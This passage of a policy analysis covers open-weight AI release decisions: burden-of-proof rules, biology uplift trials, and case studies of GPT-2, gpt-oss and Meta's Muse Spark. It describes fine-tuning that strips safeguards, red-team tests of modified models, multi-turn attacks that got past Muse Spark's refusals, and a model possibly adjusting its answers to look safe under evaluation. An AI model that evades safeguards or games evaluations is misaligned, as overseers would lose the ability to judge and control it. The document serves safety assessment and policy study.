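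Two models with the same capabilities are not duplicates if one is much easier to run. According to the same framework, running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can misuse them. Many more people could use a new model with the same capabilities if it ran on a laptop.

### Anthropic's position in July 2026

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. After the industry letter in defence of open weights, some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement Anthropic published, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

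Amodei's main concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger did not depend on whether they published the weights. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems. He thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones in these areas, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

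He proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

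Amodei wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk is "something that should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because they might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years to deploy.

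This position requires developers to have their models tested, but it doesn't assign the burden of persuasion. The statement does not define "sufficiently capable", set a pass mark, or specify what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. Supporters of either default could therefore accept every test and still disagree about whether to publish. Because testing has often left that question open, the rules must settle in advance which side loses when there is no clear answer.

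The omission also matters commercially. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. Critics including Trump administration adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that make it harder for competitors to release models. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of these companies' safety concerns are genuine, but adds that cheaper rivals have left the companies commercially vulnerable.

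Anthropic answers that it opposes protectionist bans and would exempt less capable models. Mishcon de Reya calls this exemption the right structure, but adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. The exemption protects small developers, but the open models that compete most directly with Anthropic's would be above any sensible threshold. Their developers could probably afford the tests. A rule that keeps weights private after an inconclusive result would hurt them more, because a closed developer with the same result could add filters and sell access. That difference may be justified, since filters reduce the risk, but it gives Anthropic a financial interest in how regulators treat inconclusive results.

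Anthropic has supported some rules that would apply to it too. According to Axios, it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Testing every six months suits a hosted model because the company can still change it, but tests done after a model's weights are published come too late to prevent their release.

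The US government had not adopted Anthropic's proposal by August 2026. The government's new review of frontier models was voluntary and reportedly exempted open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

### One model under every rule

The table gives each rule's answers to the four questions.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must produce evidence | Standard of proof | If the evidence is inconclusive |
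|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model reaches a set level of capability | The developer, once the model is above the threshold | Acceptable risk, as defined by whoever sets the rule | The weights stay private if the model is above the threshold; if that is in doubt, the result depends on who must prove it |
| Tiered release | An advanced model exceeds a safety threshold | The developer, using tests from safety institutes | Sufficient safety for the tier in question | The model stays in a narrower tier |
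| Staged release | The developer plans to publish weights | The developer | No substantial harm during the wait, and sufficient confidence | The model remains a hosted service |
| Comparison with public weights | Similar weights are already public | The developer | The new model is no more capable | The underlying default applies |
| Blocking only on clear evidence | A government wants to stop a release | The government | Clear evidence that release adds severe danger and blocking would reduce it | The developer may publish |
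| Mandatory testing | The model is "sufficiently capable" | The developer must have the model tested | Not stated | Not stated |

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it can break into at least 40 percent of a certain type of company network. Evaluators take a new model that a developer wants to publish, remove its refusals, and run it against 20 simulated networks. It breaks into six of them, or 30 percent. The best open-weight model already public breaks into five. With so few networks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the new model runs from about 15 to 52 percent. Its true success rate could be well below the danger level or well above it, and the test can't show which of the two models is better at breaking in.

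Under the threshold rule, the developer may publish the weights if the regulator has to prove that the model reaches 40 percent, but not if the developer has to prove that it doesn't. If the threshold were lowered to 25 percent because the weights would be open, the estimate would be above the threshold, but the interval would still include values on both sides of it.

The tiered rule would give vetted security researchers access and keep the weights from the public. Under the staged rule, the developer could sell access to the model with filters in place. If the next six months passed without incident, Barrett and colleagues' version of the staged rule would still keep the weights private until the developer was confident that release was safe. A version with only a fixed waiting period would let the developer release them once the period ended.

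The comparison rule would not help the developer, because the developer can't show that its model is no more capable than the public one. If an objector instead had to show that the new model was more capable, the objector would fail and the developer could publish. Buytaert's rule would also permit publication, since one extra network out of 20 is not clear evidence. Anthropic's proposal would have required the test, but it has no rule for deciding what to do with the result.

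A larger test would settle some of these disagreements. If the model broke into 30 percent of 200 networks, the interval would run from about 24 to 37 percent. That would show the model was below the 40 percent threshold, so the developer could publish under that rule whichever side carried the burden of proof. But the comparison with the public model would probably remain inconclusive. Evaluators would need to run each model against about 1,250 networks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 25 and 30 percent. A regulator could avoid this expense by ignoring differences of a few percentage points, but repeated small increases would then gradually raise the capability of public models.

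## Controlled experiments on misuse and on safeguards

Evaluators can get more data on how well a model breaks into simulated networks by running it again. Finding out whether a model helps people do something dangerous takes much longer, because researchers have to recruit volunteers, give the model to some of them and compare how far the two groups get. Other experiments need no volunteers and test whether a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. Anyone trying to prove a release safe or dangerous usually needs both kinds of experiment, because fragile safeguards matter only if the model would be useful to an attacker.

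### The 2025 laboratory trial

Most of the 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All participants took the same four-hour course on using language models before the researchers divided them into two groups.

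To complete the core sequence, a participant had to keep human cells growing, assemble two DNA molecules to an exact specification, and produce a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the sequence in advance as their main measure, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
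|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, everyone | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Core sequence, estimated from all tasks together | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, estimated from all tasks together | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The brackets contain either a 95 percent range or a P value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

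The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure but slightly better on almost all the others. It succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise reports no significant advantage on the hardest measure but a positive trend. The significant result for regular attenders is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and because it is one of many comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance.

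### Why the null result proves so little

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

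A null result from such a trial should therefore change people's minds only a little. Suppose someone thinks the models are equally likely to make no difference or to double the odds. Under the decision model's updating rule, learning only that the difference was not significant should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 to about 40 percent. If the alternative were a tripling, its probability would fall from 50 to about 22 percent. The actual counts, four successes against five, would lower both figures somewhat further. The trial is thus stronger evidence against the large effects that experts had forecast than against moderate ones. One of its organisers says in a post published by METR (2026) that it led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

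Suppose a regulator considers it unacceptable for a model to double a novice's success rate. The ranges for the core sequence and for a typical task both include no effect and extend to 2.62, so a developer required to rule out a doubling would fail, and so would an objector required to prove one. Whether the developer could publish an equally capable model would therefore depend on the default rule.

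Each side could also choose the measure that supports its case. A developer would cite the core sequence, where the AI group did slightly worse, and an objector would cite cell culture or the 21 steps. The core sequence was registered in advance as the main measure. Registration limits this kind of selection, and here it favours the developer, but the core sequence was also the rarest outcome and so the least informative. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

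It is not clear why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text can. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. Yet people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which suggests that heavier use alone would not have helped. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Poor use of the models is the least reassuring explanation when weights are published, because people can keep learning to use the weights and building tools around them for years after release.

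### Larger effects on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions for two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

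Access to the models raised the rate of correct answers from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it. Experts with internet access and 15 to 30 minutes per question scored 22.2 percent.

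The exception was a long virology design task on which the AI group scored 53.4 percent and the control group 58.2 percent. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the AI group's advantage because nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, a model helps an attacker less when the attacker already has the right document.

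Participants in both trials used models from the same generation, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A novice can copy a model's correct answer onto a form, but growing cells also takes steady hands and the ability to recognize healthy cells.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common biological procedure. The paper acknowledges that the pilot was too small to give statistically significant results.

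| Trial | Participants | Task | Models and safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Leading mid-2025 models, with safety classifiers off | No significant difference in completing the core sequence |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and coding tasks on a computer | Leading mid-2025 models, with ordinary safeguards | Correct answers rose from about 5% to over 17% |
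| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | A small group with no laboratory experience | One laboratory procedure | ChatGPT o1 | Too small to tell |

In all three trials, the control group could use the internet but not language models, so none of the trials measured what a new model adds to the open models already available.

### Which trials removed the safeguards

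None of the three trials tested a model that someone had fine-tuned to remove its refusals and perhaps to make it better at the task, which is possible once weights are published. Hong and colleagues came closest, because they used models without safety classifiers, but they did not alter the weights, so any trained refusals remained. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks before publishing it and tested what the model could do, but did not test how much it helped people.

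Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary safeguards in place and report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Language models and text-matching software derived this figure from what participants wrote, so anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The figure suggests that the safeguards were a minor obstacle in these tasks, but it doesn't show how often they blocked a request.

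This gap in the evidence hurts a developer more than an objector. A model that helps novices with its safeguards on should help them at least as much with the safeguards removed, so an objector can apply the result of Zhang and colleagues to open weights of similar ability. A developer can't apply a null result this way, because the remaining refusals may have limited how much the model helped. The objector still has to show that better answers on a screen lead to success in a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues did not find.

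Novices are also only one kind of attacker. METR notes that the 2025 trial directly tested a single threat, and that trials with teams of experts working on new weapons would be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before. A developer can conclude little from a null result with undergraduates about how much a model would help a trained virologist.

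### Whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

Developers could address more of these worries if they could build safeguards that attackers can't remove. Several early attempts failed when other researchers tested them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps (small updates to the weights) or fewer. Two groups later found that TAR, a method meant to make safeguards tamper-resistant, withstood fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

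Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, had done best in an earlier comparison of such methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company that adapted a model protected this way for harmless purposes could therefore disable the safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about sensitive biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. They tested the models on harmless questions related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer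 scored 46 percent on the original four-option test, so they left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after initial training.

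But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, although no combination of defences held when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the text can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument seems weaker for novices. Most members of the internet group in the laboratory trial failed even though they could search freely for eight weeks, so a model that explained what they had found might have helped them.

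The results also vary with the kind of knowledge filtered out. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out a whole field of science can build durable safeguards, but filtering out toxic language or narrow scientific topics does not. In one test on gpt-oss, filtering was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack computer systems without removing its ability to defend them.

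### Removable modules and stronger suppression

Filtering also deprives everyone of the knowledge, including vaccine researchers who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to avoid this. They added a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text labelled as virology always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only part of the time, so much of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. The developer could remove that module from the published weights and keep it for vetted laboratories.

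Roland and colleagues scored how well each model predicted text as the share of a standard model's training needed to predict equally well. Perfect removal of a topic would score 0. In a small test on children's stories, the model scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered text. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. Both scores on that topic are far above 0, probably because even a model that has never seen stories about deadlines has learned ordinary English from the other stories.

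The modules had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. In a test on scientific text and code with only half the training text labelled, modular models scored 0.60 on the subjects to be removed and filtered models scored 0.85, where lower is better. This matters for real training because a filter will miss some documents. The modular models also performed much like filtered ones at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the researchers trained each of the largest models only once.

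Roland and colleagues tested durability much less severely than O'Brien and colleagues had. Their simulated attacker had about 0.5 million tokens of data, compared with 305 million in the earlier experiment. With that little data, the modular models resisted about as well as filtered ones. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary, and expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the capability even from a filtered model.

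Anthropic mentioned the method in its July statement as a promising way to make open weights safer, but its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. It also says that the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so.

Other researchers have tried to make missing knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text and interleaved updates that made them worse at predicting medical text. With a billion-weight model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some harm to what the model was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved as models grew. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge that a model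 has already learned into newly added parts of the network, which the developer would remove before release.

All these experiments measure the resources an attack requires. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes burdensome. A developer can use such experiments to show how much data and computing power it needed to restore a capability in the attacks it tried. A regulator would then have to decide how much is enough, and the answer would differ for a lone novice and a state laboratory. An objector has an easier task than the developer, because one successful attack that needs few resources refutes a claim of durability, while supporting the claim requires many capable people to try and fail.

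The safeguard experiments also did not include novices, whom the uplift trials studied. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge, not whether a novice would do worse in a laboratory with a filtered model than with an unfiltered one. A developer that relies on filtering has to assume that a model with low scores on written questions would give little practical help. That assumption is plausible for a model with almost no knowledge of virology, but less certain for one with partial knowledge.

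### What a decisive trial would need

The number of people a trial needs depends on what it has to prove. The figures below are approximate totals across two equal groups, for a trial with an 80 percent chance of reaching its goal at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They assume that 6.6 percent of novices succeed with only the internet, as in the 2025 trial.

| Who has to prove it | What the trial has to show | If the truth is | People needed |
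|---|---|---|---|
| Objector | The model increases success | Success triples | 200 |
| Objector | The model increases success | Success doubles | 640 |
| Developer | Success does not triple | No effect | 370 |
| Developer | Success does not double | No effect | 930 |
| Developer | Success does not double | Success rises 1.4 times | 3,000 |
| Developer | Success does not rise by half | No effect | 2,700 |

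Hong and colleagues ruled out a tripling of the success rate with only 153 people because the AI group happened to do slightly worse than the internet group. If the models made no difference, a trial of that size would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of ruling out a tripling.

Ruling out a doubling becomes much harder for the developer if the model helps a little. If the true increase were 1.4 times, close to the estimate for a typical task in 2025, the trial would need about 3,000 people. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial of that size would cost about $37 million at the same rate per person. The real figure would probably be lower, because METR says most of the costs are fixed. METR also says finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

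A trial needs fewer participants if it measures a more common outcome. About 400 would give an 80 percent chance of confirming a difference in cell culture success as large as the one in the 2025 trial. But growing cells falls far short of making a weapon, and many harmless projects require the same skill. A better design would register completion of the whole sequence as the main measure and also record each step, so that the trial would still produce useful data if almost no one finished. Even completing the whole sequence in the 2025 trial did not require participants to join the steps into one procedure.

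The choice of models matters as much as the number of people. One group should have the exact weights that the developer wants to publish, after specialists have removed the refusals and trained the model for the task. A second group should have the best open model already available, modified with equal effort, and a third should have only the internet. Comparing the first two groups would measure what the release adds. The third group adds expense, but without it nobody could tell whether two equally helpful models were both harmless or both dangerous.

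Timing is harder to fix. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, including preparation, and developers launched four new frontier models during it. METR therefore proposes trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, because a company can tighten a hosted model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. For published weights, the trial would have to come before release, and the developer might wait months for the result.

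An objector's evidence would also last longer than a developer's. If a trial showed that a 2026 model greatly helped novices, a more capable model with its safeguards removed would probably help them at least as much. A developer whose model passed the same trial could publish that model, but would need new evidence for the next one.

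## How developers have decided under uncertainty

Developers have usually had no trials like these to draw on when deciding whether to publish weights. An account of one such decision is like a medical case report, which describes one patient's treatment and its outcome. The account can show what was unknown, what the developer accepted as proof, and who had to supply it.

### GPT-2 and the absence of misuse

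In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the larger ones. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the company feared that people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI also withheld the code and training data, a step that Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) calls unusual.

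OpenAI did not know whether anyone would misuse GPT-2 on a scale that mattered. It withheld the larger versions because misuse was plausible, in effect adopting a precautionary default without stating a standard of proof.

OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights in May 2019, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, on November 5. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. In August it said it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change this. The burden of proof had therefore moved, because OpenAI now planned to release the weights unless it found evidence against doing so.

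In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or documentation for doing so and no cases of it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* adds that the model's beneficial uses and discussions with other researchers also gave the company confidence to release it.

This was weak evidence that the largest version was safe. OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies, so it relied on what users revealed and what its partners found. The evidence also came from smaller versions, and OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. When Z.AI later delayed GLM-5.3, it held back the weights of a single model while people used it, whereas OpenAI permanently released a different model at each stage.

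OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also noted that motivated people could build similar models themselves, which is an argument about marginal risk. That argument also applied in February, though other developers had nine more months to catch up by November.

Critics objected to the initial withholding because OpenAI had shown what GPT-2 could write but not that anyone would use it to cause harm. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". He was not objecting to caution itself, since his institute had staged the release of its own language model, Grover.

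Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that people building much more powerful AI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, they had to generate their own evidence. This is a reason to practise careful release on a model that may be harmless, but it does not show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI based its August 2025 decision about gpt-oss on much more evidence. Özcan and colleagues note that the company had delayed the release in July for additional safety tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

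OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold called "High." In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI took on the burden of showing that gpt-oss would stay below this threshold even if someone modified it maliciously.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested gpt-oss. They trained private copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and to stop refusing requests. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They compared these copies with existing open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability level.

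| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is rarely written down | Slightly better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
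| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking competition problems | Worse | Not compared |

The modified model beat the human expert score on long written answers but did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional hacking problem to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

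OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues judged the additional risk small and say their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below the High threshold. In July, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology, which placed the threshold somewhere between the two products. The modified gpt-oss was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests, but an outsider can infer little from that about how far below the threshold it was.

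The tests also show only what OpenAI's researchers achieved with the data and tools they used, which is a lower limit on the most an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data, better tools or further training on biological texts might have produced a more capable model.

The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss exceeded them, which weakened OpenAI's case for release. Two of the three rivals, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out too late for SecureBio's tests. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and some results had margins of error several points wide.

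The outcome therefore depended on the standard of proof. If an objector had only needed to show that gpt-oss was better than existing open models at some relevant task, the troubleshooting test would have been enough. OpenAI instead asked whether the model *significantly* advanced the frontier, and concluded that it did not. Because small advances can add up, Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider absolute risk.

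SecureBio, an outside organization, helped run tests, and METR and other outside groups gave feedback. Their involvement does not answer Özcan and colleagues' objection about external oversight, because advisers can find faults in an evaluation without the power to stop the release.

According to AI Frontiers' commentary, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models. That made the release safer by comparison with other models, but it also meant that OpenAI was not giving away its best product. The case therefore can't show how OpenAI would decide if a model passed its safety tests but releasing it would lose the company many customers.

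### Meta's change of policy

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", saying it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also said on a podcast that year that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model (Fortune, 2025). By the summer of 2025 he was citing safety concerns as a reason to withhold some future systems.

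Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes it as Meta's first AI model without open weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

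Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* supports this account. After its tests, the company was "unable to rule out" that the model could materially contribute to chemical or biological attacks, and it rated the model high risk before safeguards. The evidence about marginal risk was mixed. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on obstacles that an attacker would have to overcome:

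| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

If these scores are a fair guide, withholding Muse Spark would have denied attackers more help with chemistry than with biology, which was the danger Wang emphasised. The scores do not show that Muse Spark was safe to publish, since the open models could be dangerous too. But a developer applying a comparison rule could plausibly have argued for release based on two of the three tests.

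Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best models closed. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) reports that after the company hired a new research team and formed Meta Superintelligence Labs, it began to prioritise proprietary models it could charge for. The Decoder remarks that Meta's enormous spending on AI must eventually pay for itself. This shift apparently began before Meta had Muse Spark's test results, so the biological risk may be real but is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

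On August 10, 2026, Meta returned to releasing open-weight models with Muse Glimmer. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes it as a version of Muse Spark with 30 billion weights. Nolan (2026) says in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta designed it to run on a laptop.

Zuckerberg published an essay the same day. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him calling open-source AI a "positive and important force" for preventing centralisation, but he promised to release only "some" models. He also complained that American restrictions help foreign developers.

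Openness can also serve Meta's business. Time reported in 2024 that giving away the Llama models had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote a critic who supports open-source AI but thinks that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones.

In October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a much larger model from the line it had kept closed in April. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that the model has 816 billion weights, that Meta gave it extra safety training because others can modify it, and that it passed release criteria derived from Meta's own safety framework. Mint does not report what persuaded Meta that the biological risk was now acceptable. Extra safety training alone would be weak grounds for that conclusion, because fine-tuning can undo it. Stronger grounds would be evidence that the model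 stayed below the danger threshold after hostile fine-tuning, or that newer open models had made its abilities widely available.

Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Wang said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta published no performance data for Muse Wonder. In September Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models without releasing them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. His remark is consistent with Meta's decision if a hosted service counts as a release, but in that case it does not support publishing weights.

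Meta's motives are hard to separate because safety and profit both favour keeping the newest model closed and publishing an older or smaller one. The company could give better evidence of its motives by publishing its best model when tests found little danger, or by withholding a model that had no commercial value. It has also promised a partial check on its decisions. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them. The board's effect will depend on whether it reviews a model before the weights are public and can stop the release.

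### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help with chemical or biological attacks, so it treated the model as dangerous and added safeguards. OpenAI had likewise applied its High category to ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic had acted on the possibility that Claude Opus 4 posed a high risk of helping with weapons.

This reverses the burden of proof set by a presumption of openness, because the developer must add protection when tests are inconclusive. The developer must then show that the protection works. Meta's policy allowed it to deploy Muse Spark only after it had put safeguards in place, tested them, and found that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower". Meta applied the same rule to version 1.1 in July (Meta, 2026).

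The safeguards included refusals, detection of persistent malicious use and monitoring of suspicious users. Muse Spark refused 98 percent of requests in one test on hazardous biology. But in a broader test of forbidden content, an automated attacker that adapted its questions over several turns succeeded 44.6 percent of the time. An outside team also found a few ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its service before launch.

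Meta applied different burdens of proof to different dangers. It acknowledged that it could not rule out, from the model's behaviour alone, that a sufficiently sophisticated model might deliberately adjust its answers to make an evaluation look credible. But it found insufficient evidence that Muse Spark was deliberately underperforming, and it classed the risk of losing control of the model as moderate or lower. Meta therefore counted uncertainty about biology against the model, but not this uncertainty about its behaviour. Meta could defend the difference by pointing to Muse Spark's limited ability to act on its own, but a rule based on "cannot rule out" is incomplete unless someone decides which possibilities the developer must exclude and how confidently.

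It makes sense to add safeguards to a hosted model even when the probability of danger is small, because they reduce its benefits relatively little. In the decision model, a safe model brings a gain of 1 and a dangerous one a loss of 30. Suppose that safeguards cut the loss to 3 but reduce the gain to 0.9, because the model refuses some harmless requests. The developer should then add them whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.4 percent.

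Publishing the weights is worse than withholding the model altogether only when that probability is above 3.2 percent. At 1 percent, the developer of a hosted model should add safeguards, but publishing the weights would still be better than giving nobody access. A rule against publishing weights whenever the probability justifies adding a filter would therefore keep some models private even though publishing them would do more good than harm on average.

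But developers can often offer the safeguarded service instead. At 1 percent, that service has an expected value of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for publishing the weights. An advocate of publication would have to show that open weights bring enough extra benefit to close the gap, for example by serving hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside company.

A developer can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If it can't rule out that the model would be dangerous after hostile fine-tuning, the same standard would require it to keep the weights private, unless it can remove the dangerous ability before release.

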